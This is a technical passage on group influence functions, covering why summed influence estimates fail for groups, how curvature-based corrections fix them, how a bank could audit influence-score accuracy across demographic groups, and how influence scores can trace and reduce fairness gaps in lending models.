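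The sum of the estimates is wrong because each one assumes that all the other records stay. If the bank removes only the 50 defaults, every remaining outcome is 0 and $m$ falls to 0, a change of −0.5. Removing the 49 repayments then changes nothing, because $m$ is already 0. But the sum still includes the +0.245 estimated for removing them, which was correct only while the defaults were in the data.

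Reducing the weight of all 99 records together shows the same failure. $m$ is still 0.495 at half weight, 0.459 at a tenth, and 0.251 at a hundredth. The records reinforce one another, so even a little remaining weight keeps $m$ near the group's default rate. The influence function uses only the slope at full weight, where $m$ changes little as the weight falls.

### The group's share of the curvature

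The estimate goes wrong because the Hessian changes as the records leave. Let $A$ be the Hessian of the total loss, including the penalty, and let $A_S$ be the part of it that comes from the group $S$. Adding up influence estimates gives a parameter change of $A^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i$, which uses the curvature of the full data. The one-step Newton estimate works for groups as it does for single records, with the curvature that remains after the removal:

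$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta\approx(A-A_S)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i.$$

In the ridge example, $A$ is 100, $A_S$ is 99 and the gradients add up to −0.5. Dividing that sum by $A$ gives −0.005, while dividing it by the remaining curvature, $A - A_S = 1$, gives the exact change of −0.5.

If the group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature in some direction, the Newton estimate in that direction is the influence estimate divided by $1-s$. The group in the example supplies 99% of the curvature, hence the factor of 100. (For a single record in least squares, this is the leverage correction.)

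Duplicate records show how quickly the factor can grow. Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression, removing all $c$ copies of a record with leverage $h$ has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one copy. For two copies with leverage 0.4, the ratio is 6. They call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, where removing a whole set has less effect than removing only part of it.

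When a model has several parameters, the influence estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the influence estimate for an applicant's prediction is +0.01, the sum of +0.02 from one direction and −0.01 from another. If the group accounts for 10% of the curvature in the first direction and 90% in the second, the Newton estimate is $0.02/0.9-0.01/0.1$, or about −0.08.

### Why the ranking can survive

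Despite this, sums of scores have done well in experiments. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and texts about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups (somewhat fewer for the digits), each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group in turn. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

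The estimated effects often differed greatly from the actual effects and were mostly too small. The exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test case. That loss flattens out as it approaches zero, so a linear estimate can exaggerate the improvement.

Three invented groups, each with its own parameter and a penalty of $\lambda=1$, show when a ranking survives such errors:

| Records in the group | $m$ | Estimated change | True change |
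|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.6 | −0.003 | −0.6 |
| 99 | 0.5 | −0.005 | −0.5 |
| 49 | 0.4 | −0.008 | −0.4 |

The estimates rank the groups in reverse order because they are too small by factors of 200, 100 and 50. If each group had 99 records, every estimate would be too small by a factor of 100 and the order would be right. So the accuracy of the ranking depends on whether the factors are similar across groups, not on whether they are close to 1.

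These factors are similar for many groups. If the penalty is small, a group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data and has typical features contributes about that fraction of the curvature in every direction. The factor is then $1/(1-\alpha)$, which ranges from 1.0025 for the smallest groups that Koh and colleagues tested to 1.33 for the largest. Such differences rarely change a ranking. However, Koh and colleagues often used groups that were far from typical, because they chose records with similar features or similar gradients to make the estimates fail.

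The design may also have made the groups easier to rank. About 1,200 of the 1,700 groups consisted of records with strongly positive or strongly negative scores for one of six test cases, and the largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest. The effects of such groups vary widely, which makes them easier to rank than a handful of similar-sized groups with similar effects.

Koh and colleagues also tested groups that already existed in the data. In a collection of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, the rank correlation for removing one worker's pairs was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. For the chemical and disease texts, which 28 automatic rules had labelled, the correlation for removing everything labelled by one rule was about 1. None of these groups was demographic, so the results don't establish how well the sums would rank the effects of removing,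 say, different age groups from loan data.

Influence estimates were unreliable on two datasets constructed as counterexamples. The first had 120 artificial records with 60 features each. Across the pairs of records for which the influence and Newton estimates pointed in the most different directions, there was a test case for which the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. The second dataset contained only copies of four points. Removing copies of a single point always had at least the estimated effect, but the ratio of the actual to the estimated effect was large for some points and small for others, so a low estimate didn't imply a low effect.

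Real data can behave in the same way. Rubinstein and Hopkins attribute the usual success of rankings to correction factors that are similar across records, but they found an exception in a dataset of 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs, each described by 2,048 features. The relationship between the estimated and actual effects differed considerably depending on how they chose which pictures to remove, and the estimates ranked the groups in the wrong order.

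Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested groups of similar examples in six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to an image network. The sums of the examples' individual influences ranked the groups well on handwritten digits, but the rank correlation was close to zero on the harder combinations. A bank that has checked this ranking only on random groups therefore can't rely on it for groups of similar examples.

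### Corrections and what they fix

Koh and colleagues found that the one-step Newton estimate was very close to the result of retraining on most of the datasets they tried, with larger errors on the hospital data. However, each group needs a new inverse Hessian. Computing it takes only about 125,000 operations for a logistic regression with 50 parameters, but is usually impractical for a large neural network.

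Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, avoid the new inverse by adding one more term to the influence function's series expansion. The extra term depends on the group's own Hessian, so it includes some of the interaction between records. Hu and colleagues show what such expansions do in linear regression. Along one direction, the terms build up the series

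$$\frac{1}{1-s}=1+s+s^2+\dots$$

The plain sum keeps only the first term of the series, 1, and a second-order estimate keeps $1+s$. If the group supplies a quarter of the curvature ($s = 1/4$), the added term raises the estimate from 75% to 94% of the Newton value. In the ridge example, it raises the estimate only from −0.005 to −0.00995, and reaching 90% of the true change would take about 230 terms.

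In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues' second-order estimates improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40% over first-order estimates in almost every test that removed over 36% of the data. For groups of images from the same class, the improvement was at least 15% at every group size. In a small neural network, neither estimate correlated significantly with retraining. Heo and colleagues also found the second-order term unstable. They suggest that a network's trained parameters may not change smoothly with the weight of the group, in which case there is little basis for adding higher-order terms.

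An analyst can also add up Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence functions, the leverage-corrected scores:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta\approx\sum_{i\in S}(A-A_i)^{-1}g_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the part of the Hessian that comes from record $i$. The bank can reuse the same corrected scores for any group. The sums usually stayed close to retraining even when Rubinstein and Hopkins removed up to 5% of the training data, including for the cats and dogs.

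The proof requires that different records have little in common, which is plausible when there are thousands of features. The ridge group doesn't meet this condition, because its 99 records all act on the same parameter. Each has a leverage of only 0.01, so the rescaled estimate is −0.00505.

In a later analysis, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the rescaled sum by $n/(n-k)$, where $k$ is the number of records removed and $n$ the number in the whole dataset. This is the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ for a group with typical features. When they removed random groups from 65,536 artificial records and from a collection of film reviews, this version was much more accurate than either the plain or the rescaled sum. It can't correct the estimate for a distinctive group, though. If the 99 borrowers belong to a dataset of 100,000, the extra factor is only 1.001.

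Heo and colleagues correct a different error. Their method keeps the plain estimate of the parameter change but adds a correction for the curvature of the quantity being predicted, such as the loss on a test case. It ranked groups better than the plain sum in all six of their settings and raised the rank correlation by up to 0.67. The correction also shrinks the predicted benefit of removing many similar harmful records, the case where Koh and colleagues had found exceptions to the general underestimation. If the quantity is linear in the parameters, it has no curvature and the correction is zero, so the estimate for $m$ itself stays at −0.005.

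*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) examines differences among a group's members that the sum of their estimated effects hides. A sum near zero can come from many weak effects or from strong effects that cancel. The method splits each group into clusters of records with similar estimated effects on the model. Before weighting, the clusters' contributions add up to the plain sum. The method then gives each contribution its own weight, using the group's curvature to help choose it.

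With a single cluster, this amounts to dividing the plain sum by $1-s$, where $s$ is the group's share of the curvature in the direction of the estimated change. In the ridge example, the weight would be 100 and the estimate would be exact. With two clusters, the method can also change the direction of the estimate, which matters if the group dominates the curvature in some directions but not others.

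Choi and colleagues measured accuracy by $R^2$, which, unlike rank correlation, falls when predictions are the wrong size. A single weight improved on the plain sum in all three models. Using two clusters raised $R^2$ further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for the photographs of dogs and fish and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a larger image network. But all the groups were random, and they compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response, which adjusts the existing model, rather than with retraining from scratch. The results therefore don't show how well the method would predict the effect of never having used a demographic group's records.

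In the same experiments, the plain sum tended to have a larger error when the members' scores varied more within a group, so a large spread may be a warning sign. The ridge example fits this pattern, with 50 scores on one side and 49 on the other. But a small spread doesn't guarantee a small error. If $y_i$ were the fraction of a loan that the bank lost, and that fraction were about 0.505 for all 99 loans, the scores would be identical and the sum would still be −0.005 instead of −0.5.

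| Method | Estimated change in $m$ |
|---|---|
| Sum of influence estimates | −0.005 |
| Sum plus the curvature of the predicted quantity | −0.005 |
| Rescaled influence functions | −0.00505 |
| Second-order expansion | −0.00995 |
| One cluster, weighted using the group's curvature | −0.5 |
| One-step Newton estimate | −0.5 |
| Retraining | −0.5 |

### When to retrain

Retraining is far more practical for groups than for single loans. As Ley and colleagues point out, measuring the effect of each of $k$ groups takes only $k+1$ training runs, including one with all the data. A bank with a logistic regression and ten age groups should simply retrain, since the eleven runs would take seconds or minutes.

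A neural network has to be trained several times with different seeds for each group. With ten groups, 20 seeds and five minutes per run, this takes about 18 hours. If the predicted probability of default again has a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.035. Removing a large group may well have an effect of that size.

Retraining also includes decisions that the estimates leave out. When Koh and colleagues prepared the chemical and disease texts, they used the data to select 328 features, then kept that selection fixed when they removed groups. A bank may also use a group's records to choose its features or the strength of its regularization penalty. To find out what would have happened had it never used those records, the bank has to repeat those choices without them.

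Estimates become useful when there are many groups to compare. Combining ten regions, six age bands and two sexes gives 120 groups, and testing them all with 20 seeds would take more than eight days. The bank could use corrected estimates to decide which groups to test first. It should also test any group that supplies most of the curvature in some direction, whatever its estimated effect, because that estimate can be far too small. The bank should retrain for any group, regardless of its estimate, if someone will rely on the size of the effect to challenge or defend a decision.

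Sometimes an analyst has no particular group in mind and wants to know whether removing any small set of records could reverse a result. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, cite a trial of small business loans in which removing 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Testing every set of 16 households would take more than $10^{46}$ years at one second per set.

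Picking the records with the highest individual scores is quick, but even in ordinary linear regression it can miss a set whose removal would reverse the result, because one outlier can hide the effect of another. Huang and colleagues compared several alternatives, and only one passed all their tests. It removes the record with the largest effect, refits the model, recomputes the effects and repeats. The last refit confirms any reversal this procedure finds, but if it finds none, removing a different set of the same size might still reverse the result.

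## Comparing influence scores across demographic groups

A bank's influence scores can closely match the results of retraining on average but be inaccurate for applicants from one group, who then receive worse explanations. The scores may also unevenly affect the past borrowers whose records supply the explanations, with some appearing on many applicants' lists and others on none.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have checked the accuracy of influence scores against retraining for each demographic group separately. Koh and colleagues cited demographic groups as one reason to estimate the effect of removing many records at once, but didn't test any. The reasons to expect a gap in accuracy between groups come from algebra, experiments on other small or unusual sets of data, and studies of other explanation methods.

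### A group of 4 and a group of 400

Take a model that makes the same prediction for everyone in a demographic group, namely the average outcome $m$ of the group's $n$ past borrowers. Let $e_i=y_i-m$ be the residual of borrower $i$. Without that borrower, the remaining outcomes add up to $nm-y_i$, so the prediction changes by

$$\frac{nm-y_i}{n-1}-m=-\frac{e_i}{n-1}.$$

The influence function gives $-e_i/n$, which is a fraction $1-1/n$ of the true change, or 75% in a group of 4 and 99.75% in a group of 400. If half of each group defaulted, removing one default from the group of 4 lowers the predicted default rate from 50% to 33.3%, but the estimate is 37.5%. In the group of 400, the estimate is within a thousandth of a percentage point of the true value.

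This is the same leverage error, because every borrower in this model has leverage $1/n$. Dividing each score by one minus the leverage, as Rubinstein and Hopkins do, removes it completely. In any unpenalized linear regression with a feature marking the group, each member's leverage is at least $1/n$.

For most demographic groups in a bank's data, an error of $1/n$ is negligible, where $n$ is the number of borrowers in the group. The error is larger if the model estimates more than just an average from the group's records. If those records alone determine 50 parameters, the average leverage in the group is $50/n$, which is 5% for 1,000 borrowers and 50% for 100. A bank that looks at combinations of age, sex and region will soon reach groups that small.

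Two of Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments come close to testing this. In one, they trained a logistic regression with 512 features on smaller and smaller samples of film reviews. The plain estimates got worse as the samples shrank, while the corrected ones stayed accurate. In the other, they added a wrongly labelled picture to the training data and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that same picture. The plain estimates were typically too small. An applicant who resembles only one or two past borrowers is in a similar position, though neither experiment involved demographic groups.

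### Why the choice of test matters

If an auditor removes one borrower at a time from the group-average model, every score in a group is too small by the same factor. Estimated and actual changes are therefore perfectly correlated in both the group of 4 and the group of 400, so an auditor who reports only correlations finds no gap between the groups.

Retraining on random halves of the data gives a different answer. If $k$ of the group's $n$ members remain, the true change in the prediction is $n/k$ times the estimate. In the group of 400, $k$ is nearly always between 180 and 220, so the factor stays close to 2 and the correlation between estimated and true changes is about 0.999. In a group of 4 with two defaults and two repayments, the factor varies between 1 and 4, and the correlation is 0.92 over the 15 subsets that leave at least one member. The correlations differ even though the Hessian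 is exact, training has finished and there is no randomness.

Neural networks add further sources of error. Damping can shrink the scores within a small group far more than those within a large one, as it did for the fishers. Random seeds can also make a fidelity gap appear where none exists. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) define $\lambda$ as the variance that seeds add to a prediction divided by the variance from changing the training data. With $R$ seeds per subset, the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by the noise ceiling, $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$.

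Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 in each of two groups and the auditor averages over five seeds. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 in one group and 3.4 in the other, the measured correlations are 0.77 and 0.62. Vary and colleagues found ratios this far apart between tasks, with a median of 3.43 for a network that classifies photographs, 0.39 for a small language model, and 0.19 for a network that judges whether a sentence answers a question.

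Whether $\lambda$ differs between demographic groups is unknown, and the direction of any difference is hard to guess. Predictions for a small group may depend more on the seed, which would raise $\lambda$. But they also depend more on which records remain, which would lower it. In the group-average model, dropping a random half of the data moves the prediction more than ten times as far in the group of 4 as in the group of 400.

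### Whose records fill the lists

In the group-average model, a past borrower's influence on the prediction for an applicant from the same group is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of past borrowers in that group. Their influence on applicants from other groups is zero. If their residuals are equal, a member of the group of 4 therefore has 100 times as much influence on an applicant from their own group as a member of the group of 400 has on an applicant from theirs. But if applicants come from the groups in the same proportions as past borrowers, the smaller group has only a hundredth as many applicants, so the two borrowers have the same influence averaged over all applicants. An auditor who asks whether minority records get higher scores has to specify which applicants' predictions the scores explain.

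Real models share parameters between groups, so an unusual record can affect predictions for every group. For each of 10,000 handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues found the training image that most helped a logistic regression classify it. This selected only 2,704 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 17%. The researchers' alternative, relative influence, divides each score by the square root of the record's self-influence. It selected 8,776 different images, whose correct labels had an average probability of 94%.

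Barshan and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the language of origin of surnames. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the names with the highest influence were all Russian names that the network mistook for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. The names with the highest relative influence instead ended in "kov". A bank could similarly find that the same few minority borrowers, whom its model misjudges, are among the most influential training examples for applicants from every group. Barshan and colleagues didn't test whether this happens with demographic groups.

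For 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues retrained the model without the top example under each method. The loss on the test digit rose by an average of 0.0106 with ordinary influence and 0.0086 with relative influence, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the top example under ordinary influence changed the losses on the training data about 13 times as much, so these atypical examples did affect the whole model.

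Relative influence would spread the lists over more borrowers, but it understates the influence of small groups. In the model with occupations as its only features, it cuts the fishers' 50-fold ratio to the square root of 50, or about 7, because self-influence is also inversely proportional to the occupation's size.

### Is high influence unfair?

A high score that retraining confirms accurately describes the model. There is even an argument that a good model must give rare records a lot of influence. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tests a theory that Feldman proposed a year earlier. The theory starts from the observation that many datasets have a long tail, meaning that rare and atypical examples make up a significant share of them. In a simple mathematical model of such data, a learner must memorise the labels of rare examples to get close to the best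 possible accuracy. For example, if only one past borrower resembles a new applicant, that borrower's record is the only evidence about how such people repay.

If this theory holds for loans, a bank that limited minority records to no more influence than majority records would probably make worse predictions for minority applicants. If it only rescaled the published scores, its predictions would stay the same, but applicants would get false explanations.

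High influence still exposes members of the small group to a much greater risk from each clerical error. If a clerk records a repayment as a default, the predicted default rate rises by 25 percentage points in the group of 4 and by 0.25 points in the group of 400. Members of the small group can reasonably complain about how little data the bank has on them and how carefully it checks those data. Lowering the influence scores would not give the bank more data or make its checks more careful.

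### Indirect evidence from data valuation

The closest evidence on how scores are distributed across the people in the training data comes from data valuation, which values each record by its contribution to a model's performance. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, tested six valuation methods on nine public tabular datasets. The methods were leave-one-out values, several versions of Shapley values and a related method, but none used the gradient-and-Hessian formula. They measured performance mainly as accuracy on held-out data.

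Some underrepresented groups got lower values. In a dataset on contraceptive choices, TMC-Shapley, which approximates Shapley values by sampling random orders of the records, often gave low values to the few women with many children. In a German credit dataset, deleting the lowest-valued records tended to worsen the balance between women and men under two Shapley methods. Leave-one-out values generally had a smaller effect. The effects on the balance of sexes and ages varied widely across the conditions tested.

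Leave-one-out values are the closest of these to what influence functions estimate, so the results are only weak evidence that influence scores behave the same way. The smaller effect may also come from using accuracy as the measure. Removing one record usually changes no held-out decision, and its leave-one-out value is then exactly zero. A measure based on the loss would register smaller changes.

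The low values that Naggita and LaChance describe as potential undervaluation may be correct. If a group is also rare in the held-out data, a record that helps only that group adds little to overall accuracy. Even a correct value can be a bad basis for paying people, because overall accuracy gives the most weight to the majority's interests. Calculating a separate value for each group's predictions would show how much a record helps each group.

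Their other main finding is that the choice of imputation method, which fills in missing entries, changed the order of the values, even among records with nothing missing. They deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries and then tried 12 ways of dealing with the gaps, from dropping incomplete rows to predicting the missing entries with a random forest. In one comparison, the rank agreement (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.32, so about a third of all pairs of records swapped places.

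They call such changes statistically significant because $\tau$ was below 1 with a p-value below 0.05. That p-value shows only that the two rankings were related, not that they differed by more than chance would produce. Random sampling in the Shapley methods may account for some of the difference. Still, a $\tau$ of 0.32 is low enough to worry about. If a bank's records on recent immigrants have more gaps than its other records, a routine choice about how to fill those gaps could change how those borrowers' data rank.

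### Indirect evidence from other explanations

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) directly measured fidelity gaps for feature-based explanations. They studied methods that imitate a complicated model with a simple one, and defined fidelity as how well the simple model reproduces the complicated model's predictions. They compared groups by sex or race, using data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and repeat offending.

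Their headline figure is a gap of up to 7% between groups, but some gaps in their results are much larger. One method, LIME, fits a linear model around the case being explained. When it explained a neural network that predicts income, the share of predictions it reproduced differed by 20.6 percentage points between women and men. For the bar exam, the share for the worst-explained racial group was 21.4 points below the average. When LIME explained a logistic regression instead, these gaps were 2.4 and 2.0 points.

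A linear explanation suits a logistic regression better than a neural network, so poor approximation is a likely cause. Influence functions also rely on a linear approximation, but they approximate how the model responds to the weights of its training records. A group can therefore have poor LIME explanations but accurate influence scores.

In the same study, SHAP, which assigns Shapley values to features, showed no gap between groups when it used every feature, as its mathematics guarantees, but gaps appeared when it used only some of them. The worst-explained group wasn't always the minority, so group size alone can't explain the gaps. Giving every group equal weight when fitting the decision-tree explanations didn't reliably narrow the gap, and in one case widened it.

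In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six word-scoring methods on five language models. They compared male and female texts on seven measures of explanation quality, covering faithfulness, complexity and stability. Of 5,040 combinations of model, method, measure, dataset and seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, and 54.8% also had an effect size they call "considerable". Their threshold for "considerable" was a fifth of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call small.

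Many of these tests asked the model to identify the gender in pairs of sentences that were identical except for gendered words. Differences were most common on these pairs and less common on criminal records, where gender matters less to the prediction. The largest model and a debiased one sometimes showed fewer differences. Training two models from scratch on the balanced pairs didn't help, since more than 80% of the runs still showed a difference. So balancing the training data may not be enough to equalise explanations, at least for these methods.

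In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina and compared heat maps of the regions it relied on. The share of diseased eyes that the network detected differed by 23 percentage points between ethnic groups, but the groups' average heat maps were alike, with similarities between 0.85 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical.

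This is reassuring about which parts of an image the network uses, but it is little evidence of the heat maps' fidelity, because two groups can have similar maps that are equally wrong. The comparison also left out every image that the network got wrong. It used averages, and under one of the two methods an individual patient's map had a similarity of only about 0.55 to the average for the patient's own group.

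Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, give the clearest account of how a gap between groups can arise without any reference to the group. They had five language models turn SHAP values into written explanations of adverse decisions in lending, education and employment, and found 19 differences in accuracy between groups or between versions of the instructions, none of them in the two most accurate models.

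In one dataset, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. In the sample, 53% of women and 26% of men had this much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important feature's effect right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The same error affected young employees, and relabelling them as older barely changed the model's accuracy. Hiding protected characteristics doesn't remove this kind of error, because it depends on work experience.

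High leverage could cause errors in a group's influence scores in the same way, if unusual incomes or short credit histories are more common in that group.

### How to audit the gap

An auditor can find out directly by extending the usual retraining test to compare groups. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version without groups, in which repeatedly resampling the results gives a 95% bootstrap interval for the linear datamodeling score. An auditor could test a bank's neural network by group as follows.

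1. Sample people from each group who weren't in the training data, with equal numbers from each group where possible.
2. Retrain the network on random halves of the data, using at least two new seeds for each half. The same retrained networks serve for everyone in the sample.
3. For each person, correlate the summed scores with the actual changes in the prediction, as in the linear datamodeling score.
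4. Estimate the noise ceiling for each group and correct the correlations for it.
5. Average the corrected correlations within each group, take the difference, and bootstrap it.
6. Repeat the comparison among people with similar losses and similar distances from the cut-off for approval, and then with groups of equal size.

For the fourth step, Vary and colleagues first measure how much the prediction varies between seeds on the same half of the data. Averaging this over all the halves gives the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If $\bar f$ is the prediction averaged over $R$ seeds and $g$ is the sum of the scores, the corrected correlation is

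$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar f,g)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(g)\left(\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)-\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R\right)}}.$$

Two seeds per half can be enough, but a very noisy group needs more. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues capped the noise the formula could subtract to keep it stable. The cap leaves some of the distortion in place when $\lambda/R$ is above 3, so too few seeds could create a false gap between a noisy group and a less noisy one. Rank correlations are also biased when there are few subsets. After correcting for this bias, Vary and colleagues got the same accuracy from 32 subsets as the ordinary calculation did from 96.

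The bootstrap has to resample the halves as well as the people. Everyone's correlation depends on the same retrained networks, so an unlucky draw of halves affects a whole group at once. Resampling only the people would make the interval too narrow.

Suppose a bank has 98,000 past loans to a majority group and 2,000 to a minority group. It samples 200 people from each group and retrains its model on 50 random halves of the loan data, using four random seeds for each half. At five minutes per run, the 200 runs take about 17 hours. All the results below are invented, and for simplicity everyone in a group has the same noise ratio.

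| | Majority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured correlation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Noise ratio $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 3.0 | |
| Noise ceiling with four seeds | 0.94 | 0.76 | |
| Corrected correlation | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Actual change per unit of estimated change | 2.0 | 2.2 | |

More than half of the measured gap comes from noise. If the bootstrap interval for the corrected gap runs from 0.02 to 0.14, the bank has evidence that the scores are less accurate for the minority, though the gap could be very small. The bank should still publish the noise ratios, because someone refused a loan would want to know how much the seed affects the prediction. A ratio of 3.0 means that the seed affects a minority applicant's prediction more than dropping half of the data does.

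The last row of the table gives the slope of a line fitted to the actual changes against the estimated ones. Unlike a correlation, the slope shows whether the estimates are too large or too small, and noise from seeds doesn't bias it. Removing half of the data makes the actual change roughly twice the estimated one, so a slope near 2 is normal. In the group-average model, the slope is 2.0 for the group of 400 and 2.33 for the group of 4. A slope of 2.2 for the minority would therefore suggest that its scores are about 10% too small compared with the majority's.

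Next, the bank matches each minority member of the sample with a majority member who has a similar loss and a similar distance from the cut-off. If the gap falls to 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10, the scores are probably worse for cases that are difficult for the network, and the minority has more of those. The bank can then look for a remedy in how difficult cases are scored, but the original gap doesn't become acceptable, since minority applicants still receive less accurate lists.

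For this comparison, past borrowers whom the bank left out of the training data are more useful than refused applicants, because the bank knows the borrowers' outcomes. For a refused applicant, the bank has to calculate the loss using the label that the model predicted. That loss depends only on the predicted probability, which also determines the applicant's distance from the cut-off. The drawback of using past borrowers is that they don't include anyone the bank turned away.

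With only two groups, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of belonging to the minority group from the effect of that group's smaller size. To test the effect of size, the bank could train another network on 2,000 loans from each group and repeat the audit. If the gap remains, size isn't the only cause. If it disappears, size is the likely cause, although the second network would also have far less training data overall.

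Small samples limit what any audit can find. If the correlation varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, sampling 200 people from each group gives the gap a standard error of 0.02, not counting the uncertainty from the halves. With only 30 people from the minority, the standard error is about 0.04, and the audit could easily miss a true gap of 0.08. The groups for which the algebra predicts the largest errors are therefore also the hardest to audit. Balagopalan and colleagues left out combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together, because the samples were too small.

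The audit is easier with a logistic regression because the bank can compare the groups using the noise-free check of each person's top 100 loans. It can also apply the leverage correction first and see whether any gap remains.

The bank can also compare groups in the training data by counting whose records appear among the ten highest-scoring for each applicant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that minority borrowers hold 60% of the places on minority applicants' lists and 5% of those on majority applicants' lists. If 2% of applicants are from the minority, its borrowers hold about 6% of all places, three times their share of the data. To check the scores, the bank should then remove some of these records and an equal number of high-scoring majority records, and retrain. With a neural network, it would have to remove them in batches. If the scores predict the effects of removal equally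 well for both sets, the minority's records are as influential as their scores imply.

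## Tracing a fairness gap to training examples and reducing it

Even if a bank's influence scores are equally accurate for every group, its model may approve far fewer applicants from one group than from another. An influence function can estimate how much each past loan contributes to that gap. The analyst replaces the loss for one applicant with a measure of the gap and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Several research teams have used the resulting scores to repair models by deleting, reweighting or rewriting training records.

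### Scoring each record's effect on the gap

Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the model's probability that an applicant with features $x$ will repay, and let $a$ and $b$ be two groups in a validation set, a collection of cases that the bank kept out of training. A smooth version of the demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' average probabilities:

$$M(\theta)=\left|\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{j\in a}h_\theta(x_j)-\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{j\in b}h_\theta(x_j)\right|.$$

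Removing record $i$ moves the parameters by about $\frac1n H^{-1}g_i$, so the chain rule gives its score for the gap:

$$s_i^{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla M(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i\;\approx\;M(\hat\theta_{-i})-M(\hat\theta).$$

A negative score means that removing the record should narrow the gap. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022), use the opposite sign. For equalized odds, they compute one gap among people with a positive outcome and one among people with a negative outcome, and add the two. A bank can compute these gaps only from people whose outcomes it knows.

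Estimating how each of 100,000 training loans affects the fairness gap takes about as much computation as estimating how each affects the prediction for one applicant. The bank needs to know the demographic group of each person in the validation set, but not of the past borrowers in the training data.

Suppose a model's prediction for each person is the repayment rate of past borrowers in their group. If eight of ten majority borrowers and two of five minority borrowers repaid, the model predicts 80% for the majority and 40% for the minority, a gap of 40 percentage points.

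| Removed record | Number of such records | Estimated change in gap | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, repaid | 8 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Majority, defaulted | 2 | +8.0 | +8.9 |
| Minority, repaid | 2 | +12.0 | +15.0 |
| Minority, defaulted | 3 | −8.0 | −10.0 |

Eleven of the fifteen records have negative scores, which add up to −40 points. Deleting all eleven leaves two majority defaults and two minority repayments, so the retrained model predicts 0% for the majority and 100% for the minority. The gap is now 100 points in the other direction, although the scores implied that it would close completely.

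Sattigeri and colleagues prove that deleting every record that widens the gap is the best possible deletion if the linear estimate is accurate. The example shows that the estimate can be very inaccurate when many records are deleted at once. They found that deleting only the records with the largest effects worked better.

### Why the measure has to be smooth

A bank approves or refuses applicants, so the gap that matters to them is the difference in approval rates between groups. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the derivative of an approval rate is zero almost everywhere. When an applicant does cross the cut-off, the rate jumps and has no derivative. Researchers therefore replace the rates with differentiable substitutes, as *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) describes. The paper also covers models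 trained with a penalty on the gap. Each training record influences such a model through both the ordinary loss and the penalty, and the paper derives a separate term for each.

An analyst could avoid smoothing by estimating the new parameters and recounting the decisions, but most records would then score exactly zero, as they do in data valuation based on accuracy.

The stand-in can also misrepresent the decisions. Suppose the bank in the example approves anyone with a predicted repayment rate of at least 50%. It approves the whole majority and refuses the whole minority, a gap of 100 points in approvals. Deleting one minority default raises the minority's predicted rate to 50%, so the bank approves everyone and the approval gap disappears, but the smooth gap falls only from 40 points to 30. The influence estimate of the minority's new rate is 48%, just below the cut-off, so it wrongly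 implies that the bank would still refuse them. The smooth gap can also shrink without changing any decision, as it would if a repair moved the predictions to 60% and 49%, a gap of 11 points.

To follow the decisions more closely, the analyst can replace the predicted rate $p$ with $\sigma((p-0.5)/\tau)$, where a smaller $\tau$ makes the curve steeper around the cut-off. With $\tau=0.1$, the smooth gap is 68 points and the score for a minority default is −16 points. With $\tau=0.01$, the gap is almost exactly the correct 100 points, but the score shrinks to −0.04 points because the curve is almost flat at 40%. Steep curves make the scores depend mostly on applicants close to the cut-off.

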